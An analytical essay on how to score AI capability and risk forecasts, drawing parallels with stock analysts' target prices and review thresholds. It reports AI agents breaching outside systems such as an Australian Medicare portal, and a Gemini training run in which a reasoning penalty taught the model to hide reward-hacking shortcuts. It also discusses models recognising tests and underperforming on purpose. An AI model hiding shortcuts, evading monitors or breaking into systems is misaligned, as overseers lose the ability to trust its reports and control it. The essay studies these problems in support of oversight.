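Benchmark scores are the closest equivalent to share prices, because a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, included an expected score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems. Checking this prediction required no interpretation. That August, a commenter on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best score so far was 75%, while the scenario's prediction was 85% by the end of the month.

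Task lengths take more work. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures. In simplified form:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

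Predictions that AI will be "useful" are harder to score, because two people could accept the same figures and still disagree about whether the prediction came true. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overstated what AI can do in practice. But METR had warned that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and staff may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

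Predictions about jobs are also hard to score. In July 2025 an interviewer reminded Anthropic's Dario Amodei of his warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025). Employment statistics could show whether half of those jobs had disappeared, but not whether AI was the cause. And because Amodei said "could", the warning wouldn't be proved wrong even if none of them disappeared.

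Predictions that are easy to score are also unrepresentative. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A record limited to predictions that are easy to score would mainly cover the fields where AI is improving fastest.

### The Brier score

When an event either happens or doesn't, a forecaster can state a probability, and the usual way to mark it is the Brier score. Let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

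Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten incidents a 5% chance, another gives each of the same ten a 20% chance, and two of them occur.

| Forecast for each event | (p − o)² for each of the two that occurred | (p − o)² for each of the eight that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
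| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | (2 × 0.9025 + 8 × 0.0025) ÷ 10 = 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.16 |

The 5% forecaster gained on the eight cases without incidents but lost more on the two with incidents. The Brier score is a mean squared error, so it splits into squared bias and variance, as errors in target prices do. The 5% forecasts were 15 percentage points too low on average, and the square of that bias, 0.15² = 0.0225, equals the gap between the two forecasters' scores.

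Neither forecaster could tell which incidents would occur. Someone who gave a 60% chance to the two that occurred and 10% to the rest would have scored 0.04. Forecasters who can tell risky cases from safe ones score much better than those who only match the overall rate, whose scores are modest.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is:

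q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Mean absolute error, a reasonable measure for target prices, does not have this property. The expected absolute error is q + p(1 − 2q), which is smallest at p = 0 whenever q is below one half. Under that rule, a developer that believed an incident had a 20% chance would get its best expected score by publishing 0%.

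Ten events are too few to judge either forecaster with much confidence. If the incidents were independent and each really had a 5% chance, two or more of the ten would still occur about 9% of the time. If only one had occurred, the 5% forecaster would have had the better score, 0.0925 against 0.10.

### Rare events

Most risks in AI safety reports are supposed to be much less likely than two in ten. As long as the predicted event doesn't happen, the forecaster who gave it the lower probability scores better, whether or not that probability was right.

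Ruling out even a moderate risk takes a long record of forecasts in which the event never happened. If each event has a 5% chance and the events are independent, the chance that none of n events occurs is 0.95ⁿ. That chance is 5.1% after 58 forecasts and 4.8% after 59, so rejecting a true rate of 5% at the usual 5% significance level takes 59 forecasts without an event. Rejecting a rate of 1% takes 299, and a rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

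A developer that made ten such predictions a year would need six years to reach 59. In practice it would need longer, because predictions about models with the same training methods and safeguards are not independent.

The Brier score also hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 for that event, and one who gave it a 0.01% chance scores 0.9998. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives a penalty of −ln(p) when an event happens, where p is the probability the forecaster gave it. The two penalties are 4.6 and 9.2, which better reflects how much more wrong the second forecaster was. But a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty.

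A developer can test a model thousands of times, which gives more cases than real-world events can provide. If about 3,000 independent runs showed no sabotage, a sabotage rate above one in a thousand would be implausible. But that conclusion applies only to situations like the test, and it fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

Forecasters of AI catastrophes can at best be judged on smaller events that might come first, such as a model breaking into an outside system or switching off its own monitoring. Predicting these well shows some judgment about how models misbehave, but how far that judgment extends to events that have never happened is a matter of opinion.

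### Amodei's forecast about code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made two forecasts about programming at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York. He thought that "in three to six months" the world would be at the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI "may be" writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

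The first deadline therefore fell on 10 September 2025 at the latest. Amodei did not specify in the forecast whose code he meant. If he meant code in general, the forecast almost certainly failed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher was still using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026, almost four months after the deadline. Programmers can get code from AI without using agents, but it is hard to believe that AI was writing 90% of the world's code when an AI company's own researchers used agents so little.

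If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, the forecast may have been correct. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it had come true at Anthropic and at some of its customers. Anthropic holds the evidence, and even a complete log might not settle the question, because a company could count lines written or lines kept, and could include or leave out code that a person had heavily edited.

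Amodei also told Patel that AI progress as a whole had gone roughly as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a trend over a decade, but a forecast with a six-month deadline would be nearly certain to pass if it were given the same margin.

Amodei gave no probability with his code forecast. If a scorer reads "I think we'll be there" as 70%, the penalty is 0.49 if the forecast fails and 0.09 if it comes true. If the scorer reads "may be" as 50%, the penalty for the second forecast is 0.25 either way. Later in March 2025, a scorer would have had to ask Amodei which probabilities he meant, and by September he would have known which answer gave him the better score.

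In the same talk, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that in two, three or perhaps four years AI models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields. The probability is fairly clear, but it is unclear what would count as that level of intelligence, and the deadline could be any time from March 2027 to March 2029.

### OpenAI's research intern

On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Other reports described the goal differently. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, wrote that OpenAI was "tracking toward" an intern-level assistant,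 while The Information called it a "very specific prediction" by the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Scorers need to know whether a statement is a goal or a prediction, because a company can miss an ambitious goal without having misjudged its chances of meeting it.

OpenAI attached no test to its goal of building an automated research intern. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

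Much of the evidence OpenAI published concerned how heavily its researchers used agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That shows enthusiasm and perhaps usefulness, but agents can run for long hours and still do poor work. The data on success were more relevant. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

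New figures followed in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model. Neither figure covers tasks that take a few days. The figures also don't contradict the September definition, because it allows for human direction and a system "can" do a three-day task if it has ever done one.

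OpenAI met its own definition, according to its own evidence, but nobody can score the October 2025 goal as first worded. The goal for March 2028 is still open. OpenAI could define it now by publishing which kinds of task count, what success rate is required, how much help a person may give and who the outside grader will be.

### METR's ceiling for April 2026

In November 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It then projected how far OpenAI's models could get by April 2026 if past trends continued. It resampled its data many times, calculated a growth rate from each sample and extended each rate forward. The 97.5th percentile of the results was 13 hours 25 minutes, a ceiling the models should have had only about a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding.

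As far as outsiders could tell, METR's projected ceiling held. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) reports that, as of 7 April 2026, the longest time horizon METR had published for any company's model was about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But METR's projection also allowed for models that OpenAI had built and not yet released, and no public measurement covers those.

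Nobody should give METR much credit for one ceiling that held, since a forecaster who always says "under a thousand hours" will rarely be wrong. A proper scoring rule for a 97.5% ceiling also charges for caution. If u is the ceiling and y the outcome:

- penalty = 0.975 × (y − u) when the outcome is above the ceiling
- penalty = 0.025 × (u − y) when it is below

Suppose the outcome was 10 hours. METR's ceiling would receive a penalty of 0.09, and a more cautious ceiling of 100 hours would receive 2.25. If the outcome had been 20 hours, the penalties would have been 6.4 for METR's ceiling and 2.0 for the cautious one.

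Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR early in 2026, made a forecast that tests the trend more sharply. On 14 January, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, and a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 came out in February, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

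With a few weeks of the year left, the January forecast looks very good and the March correction looks like the mistake. An archive would record a hit if it kept only the January forecast, but a large miss if it kept only the correction. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Cotra's March figure was a guess about tasks like those in METR's old set, and Cotra doubted that METR could measure such long horizons at all.

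### When the measuring instrument changes

In April 2026, two forecasters estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, before METR had measured it. Donahue predicted 16 hours from the model's scores on other benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* predicted 87 hours, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and estimating that the new model was 2.86 doublings ahead. On 8 May, METR added an early version of the model to its chart and noted that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR's result therefore could not show which forecast was better, although one was more than five times the other.

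Measurements just below that limit were also rough. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had enlarged its task set in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But according to METR (2026), only five of the 31 had human completion times measured from people doing the tasks. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published figures.

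In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exactly known. The estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. If the November result has a similar weakness, its 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Predicting the rate of growth is therefore safer than predicting a number of hours.

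Even the rate may hide steps of unequal difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Fithian replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one and used proper scoring rules to compare how well each predicted results not used to fit it. The flexible curve did better.

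An AI system's measured time horizon can depend on the version of the test, a problem that share prices don't have. Anyone who predicts a time horizon should name the version and say in advance whether the prediction lapses or carries over if the test is replaced before the deadline.

### Words in place of numbers

METR also made vaguer predictions in its November 2025 report. It called the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over the next six months "very low". It was more precise about what might lead to a takeover, judging it "unlikely" that the models would speed up AI research more than tenfold. This prediction defines the event, though it doesn't give a numerical probability.

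Forecasters who use words instead of numbers can choose their probability after they know the outcome. Suppose a developer calls an accident "very unlikely" and it happens. Readers who took the phrase to mean 10% would give the forecast a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of 2.3. Readers who took it to mean 0.1% would give it 0.998 and 6.9. The developer can say it meant 10%, though it could have said 0.1% if the accident hadn't happened.

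Regulators made banks print what each stock rating meant. An AI developer could likewise print a scale in every risk report, defining "very unlikely", for example, as a 1 to 5% chance over the next twelve months. A scorer could then use the middle of the range. This is cruder than asking for a number, but it would suit writers who feel that giving a single number would overstate their precision.

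### Outcomes that outsiders supply

Even a precise prediction can't be scored until someone establishes what happened, and for AI incidents that is usually the developer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. Anyone who scored predictions about OpenAI's agents at the end of June would have missed many of these cases. The count is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the agents were used and how hard the company looked for misbehavior.

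In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance that an OpenAI agent would break into a government system by the end of July. In August, a scorer would have recorded the outcome as "no" and given the forecast a score of 0.01. In September, the scorer would have had to change the outcome to "yes" and the score to 0.81.

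The victim of a break-in is in principle a good independent witness, because it has its own logs and no reason to protect the developer. But it has to notice the break-in or be told about it, and it may disagree with others about how much the incident mattered. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". A prediction about "serious" incidents could therefore have been scored as right or wrong.

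Outside testers can produce outcomes for scoring predictions before anyone is harmed. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that it might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in the company's safety framework. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

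This case is about as close as AI has come to an analyst's rating followed by an independent price. The developer made a dated judgment, and almost four months later a public institute reported a consistent result from its own test. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

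The test could also have confirmed the rating more easily than refuted it, because if the models had failed, OpenAI could have replied that the institute had not drawn out their full ability. The rating was also alarming, whereas the worry about developers, as about analysts, is that they reassure people too readily. Outside tests would therefore be more revealing when a developer has rated a model as safe.

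### Warnings that prevent what they predict

An analyst's "buy" recommendation can help make itself come true, because clients buy the stock and push its price towards the target. A warning about AI tends to make the predicted harm less likely, because people who believe it try to stop the harm.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows how this happens. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used to train them and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it moved Astra to more secure research environments. Suppose that in early July an employee had put the chance of another such breach by the end of the year at 40%, and that none occurred. The employee's Brier score would be 0.16, worse than the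 0.0025 of a colleague who had said 5%. But the first employee may have been right about the danger and may even have helped to avert it.

Conditional predictions solve part of this problem. Before managers decide whether to restrict a model's access, the forecaster gives two probabilities for the same event, such as 40% if the model keeps its current access and 4% if the company restricts it. After the decision, a scorer grades the prediction whose condition was met and cancels the other, so the forecaster doesn't lose points when the company acts on a warning.

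Managers will usually restrict a model when the first number is high, so the most alarming predictions would almost always be cancelled rather than scored, and a forecaster could exaggerate them without hurting their record. A test like the British institute's can supply the missing evidence by showing what a model does with its safeguards off, in a place where it can do no damage. Developers could also record every serious attempt that a safeguard blocked. If the restricted model tried to break out 30 times by December and failed each time, the forecaster who had said 40% would have some evidence for that number.

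Restrictions on one model can also make predictions about other models outdated. In the week after OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A forecaster who had assumed that the other models would get little further training would have needed to revise their predictions that week and keep the old ones on file.

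## How people change what they report once it is measured

A rule can change the numbers it is meant to check, because people learn which figures lead to a review, a promotion or a penalty, and some adjust those figures without improving the work behind them. Stock analysts did this after the Global Settlement. AI developers have similar opportunities, and training can teach a model to do much the same.

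### The 10% line

The settlement required each sanctioned bank's review committee to examine "material" changes to target prices, but let the banks define "material". UBS set the threshold at 10%, so an analyst there could make a smaller change without review. Piorkowski (2024), in *Equity Research Departments' Internal Review Policies and Analysts' Information Production*, tested whether analysts used such thresholds to avoid review. The data cover 93,911 target changes at nine of the twelve banks, from 2000 to 2002 and from 2004 to 2006. They exclude target changes made alongside a rating change, because the committee had to review those whatever their size.

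If nobody is avoiding the line, changes of 9.5% should be about as common as changes of 10.5%. The test sorts the changes into narrow bands by size, whether the target went up or down. It then fits one smooth curve to the counts below 10% and another to the counts above, and compares the heights at which the two curves reach the line:

jump = ln(height just above 10%) − ln(height just below 10%)

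A jump of −0.69 would mean that changes just above the line were half as common as those just below it. Dividing the jump by its standard error gives a t-statistic, and a value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Bank | t-statistic, 2000 to 2002 | t-statistic, 2004 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | 1.58 | −12.32 |
| The other eight banks combined | 6.33 | 3.69 |
| Lehman Brothers | No significant drop | −9.29 |
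| Morgan Stanley, without changes of exactly 10% | No significant drop | −5.69 |

The positive figures arise because analysts like round numbers and the test counts changes of exactly 10% as above the threshold. At Morgan Stanley, the drop appears only without those changes. One would expect this if its committee reviewed only changes of more than 10%, since a change of exactly 10% would then avoid review.

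The evidence is strongest for UBS, the only bank known to have published its limit, though the document dates from 2021. Piorkowski asked the other banks for their policies and got no answer. The SEC refused to release the independent monitors' reports. Analysts at Lehman and Morgan Stanley may have had some other reason to stay below 10%.

An analyst who wants to raise a target from $100 to $115 can avoid review by going to $105 first, a rise of 5%, and then to $115, a rise of 9.5%. After the settlement, UBS analysts made about 0.3 fewer large changes per company each year, and about one more small change, compared with analysts at the other sanctioned banks. That is more than three extra small changes for each large one lost, so splitting large changes in two cannot easily explain the whole increase. UBS analysts had also changed their targets relatively often in 2001, before the committee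 had its new duties. The sudden drop at 10% is therefore better evidence of avoidance than the rise in small changes.

Review also delayed reports. Piorkowski looked at analysts' first earnings forecasts after a company's quarterly results, in cases where the analyst also changed the target price. At the three banks that seem to have used the 10% line, the delay for large changes grew by about 40% relative to the comparison groups, or roughly three trading days on average. A few very late reports pull that average up, since the typical report came out one day after the results. The delay was concentrated in cases where the results were little surprise, and Piorkowski found no significant slowdown when the news was big and clients were waiting.

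Judged against the share price six months later, the reviewed targets were no less optimistic than the others and no more accurate. There was weak evidence that the earnings forecasts in the same reports became less optimistic. Banks without a fixed threshold for review may also have reviewed some large changes, which would hide part of any benefit. Analysts had some control over which changes reached the committee, so the study can't show how review would affect a randomly chosen change.

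A review triggered by change can also miss an overoptimistic target that an analyst leaves in place. This matters because affiliated analysts in Britain were slow to downgrade. The SEC partly foresaw the problem, and the settlement also required the committees to check periodically whether a rating or target should change. No study appears to have tested whether those checks helped.

### Whether accuracy paid

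Paying analysts for accuracy gives them more reason to improve their forecasts and less reason to manage appearances. The settlement required banks to reward measured quality and accuracy, but a bank could comply and still pay a popular analyst more than an accurate one. It could also consider client interest in the analyst's industry, the analyst's productivity and seniority, and what other firms would pay. Pay could also rise with the revenue of the whole firm, including investment banking.

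Banks keep individual pay secret, so evidence on it is rare. *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) uses records from a large bank, mostly from before the settlement. Pay rose with an analyst's *Institutional Investor* ranking and contribution to investment banking. The study found no link between pay and the accuracy of earnings forecasts, although inaccurate analysts were more likely to leave.

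Hong and Kubik (2003) found that, among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than their competitors were more likely to move to a better brokerage. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* (Horton, Serafeim and Wu, 2017), which summarises that work, adds that accuracy counted for less and optimism for more when the analyst's employer had banking ties to the company the analyst covered.

But companies also like to announce earnings that beat the forecasts, so they do not want optimism all year round. Companies that beat forecasts earn higher returns for their shareholders. Analysts can help by starting high and cutting their forecasts as the announcement approaches. In data from 1996 to 2002, forecasts made more than 180 days ahead were too high on average, those made 91 to 180 days ahead were about right, and those made in the last 90 days were too low. Honest analysts would also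 revise their forecasts as they learned more, but their final forecasts would not be predictably too low.

This pattern can make a simple score misleading. Suppose a company earns $1.00 a share. One analyst forecasts $1.10 for nine months and then $0.98 for the last three. Another forecasts $1.03 all year.

| Way of scoring | First analyst's error | Second analyst's error |
|---|---|---|
| Last forecast only | 2 cents | 3 cents |
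| Average over the year | 8 cents | 3 cents |

If a bank scored only the last forecast, an analyst who corrected a poor forecast just before the results could outscore one whose clients had the better number for most of the year. An AI developer could gain in the same way by revising a probability the day before the deadline, if only the revision were scored. A fairer score would average the errors over every day the prediction stood.

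Horton and colleagues tested whether analysts used this pattern to get jobs. They studied analysts who covered banks, because a bank with a research department might hire them. From 1999 to 2006, analysts outside the top investment banks made higher first forecasts and lower last forecasts for possible employers than for banks with no research department. Those whose last forecasts for possible employers were pessimistic were more likely to move to a more prestigious firm. Doing the same for banks that could not have hired them brought no such advantage.

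The pattern became stronger after the Global Settlement, possibly because investment banks had cut research spending by more than 40% from its 2000 level, which made good jobs scarcer. The settlement's rules targeted pressure from a bank's own dealmakers, but not an analyst's hope of being hired by the company they were rating. AI evaluators face the same conflict of interest whenever the developer they are testing is also the most attractive employer in their field.

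### Easy thresholds, narrow tests and safe predictions

AI developers choose many of the standards others judge them by, including the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test for a dangerous ability in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The testers then compare how many in each group succeed.

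A developer could make the result reassuring without falsifying anything. If the steps are so hard that almost no novice finishes, or so easy that almost everyone does, the model will appear to make little difference. The developer could also test only the steps where its model is weakest. A reader who sees the conclusion but not the test design could not tell.

Outsiders could look for results that cluster just on the safe side of a threshold, as target changes did at UBS. METR's figure of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's indicators, just under the company's threshold of two, is worth checking. But it is not evidence that anyone adjusted the figure, since some unadjusted results will fall just short of any threshold. Piorkowski's test worked because analysts changed their targets tens of thousands of times. A developer makes perhaps a few dozen threshold judgments a year, so researchers would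 have to pool results from many developers, and most of those results are not public.

Developers can improve a prediction record by choosing easy questions. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but it doesn't stop a forecaster from picking events that almost certainly won't happen. Suppose a developer has a Brier score of 0.16 on ten difficult predictions. It adds 90 predictions about near-impossible events, gives each a 1% chance, and none occurs. Each of those scores 0.0001, so the overall score becomes:

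(10 × 0.16 + 90 × 0.0001) ÷ 100 = 0.016

The score looks ten times better, although the developer is no better at forecasting. Comparing developers only on questions they all had to answer would remove the advantage.

### The argument over perplexity

In November and December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about how a measure might change once developers had to stay within a limit on it. The measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens, then:

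log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and a perfect one would score 0. Researchers also call this score the pretraining loss, because it describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text.

On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should share this measure and use it in common safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. The figures cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which had been kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76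 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

This is a better track record than most that developers publish, because it uses one measure for several years of models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

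Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

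A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Research from Anthropic"), lists them. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. Developers can move the number by changing how they train the model or how they format the test. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The summary includes these figures for OpenAI's models, with a general index of capability beside the loss:

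| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly equal losses, while their index rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the progress in that time came from later training.

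A developer under such a limit would want its loss to look high, the opposite of what it wants when it advertises a model. It might leave code similar to the test text out of pretraining, or present the test in an unfamiliar format. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders could not repeat the test. They can compare only how fast the losses fall at two companies, not the losses themselves. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Anthropic's warning that developers waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

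Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would have to obey any common limit, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the best evidence for its argument comes from OpenAI's models. The argument is strongest against a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki had proposed using other measurements as well. It also does not count against publishing the figures. OpenAI trained these models before anyone had to keep their loss above a limit, so they provide a baseline, as the UBS targets of 2000 to 2002 did. If developers later adopted a limit and their models' loss stopped falling while other measures of ability kept rising, outsiders would have reason to ask why.

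### Google's accidental penalty

Google found a clearer case of a measure losing its value during training. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating, such as taking a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

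Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have made it seem that the model had become much more honest. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

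This was one accident in one training run, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the mechanism is simple enough to expect in other settings, because disclosing less avoids a penalty that depends on disclosure. A regulator that fined developers for every incident in their published histories would probably see fewer incidents published, and could not tell from the count whether the models had improved.

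### Tests that a model recognises

Although a company's managers can arrange its accounts to meet a forecast, a share does not behave differently because an analyst is watching it. But if something in a task reveals that it is a test, an AI model may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities. Developers check for this. For example, the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

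Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, and behaves as usual in the rest. Then:

measured rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × true rate

If testers see misbehaviour in 1% of runs, the true rate depends heavily on a number they may not know.

| Share of tests recognised | True rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 20% |

More runs would make the 1% figure more precise but no more accurate. The bias would also be hard to see in a track record, because a developer could report every test honestly, predict the next test correctly and still be wrong about how the model behaves in real use.

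A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, if it does something in an obvious simulation that it would refuse to do to a real person. But a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may do real damage. The instructions given to the Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 described a simulation, but the models were online.

### Making the numbers harder to manage

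Random review would have removed much of the reward for splitting a large target change into smaller ones. Suppose a committee examined every large change and a random 20% of the rest. An analyst who made two small changes would face a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance of at least one review, compared with 20% for a single small change. The committee could also add up changes over three months, so that moving from $100 to $105 to $115 counted as a 15% change. An AI regulator could use the same two rules to decide which model updates need a full risk assessment, since developers could otherwise avoid one by releasing a large improvement as several small ones.

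Varied tests make it harder to prepare a model for one set of questions. Testers could keep some old questions to compare models over time, and add new ones of similar difficulty that the developer has never seen. A model that scores 90% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones has probably learned something specific to the old set. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, which testers can check by giving both to people or to other models.

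Testers can also vary how realistic a task looks. If misbehaviour becomes more common as tasks look more like ordinary work, the results from the less realistic tasks were too reassuring. If nothing changes, either the model behaves the same way everywhere or the new tasks still look like tests. Reviewing records of real use can help testers tell which.

Unannounced checks need people inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. These evaluators could pick a past week at random and compare the company's published statements with its records from that week. Neither staff nor the model would have had any warning. But the plan depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

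Several measures are harder to manipulate than one. Anthropic proposes to track how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. If a developer moved effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning to stay within a limit on loss, the computing figures might show the shift.

The way a rule combines measures matters as much as the number of measures. A developer that must stop when any one of three measures passes its limit has to manage all three to keep going, while a developer that must stop only when all three have passed can manage just one. The stricter rule will also stop some developers because of measurement error, so a breach should lead first to an outside review, and to a halt only if the reviewers confirm the result. The regulator would need to fix the list of measures in advance, because a developer that can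 choose among a dozen afterwards will usually find one that looks good.

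## Whether readers make use of disclosures

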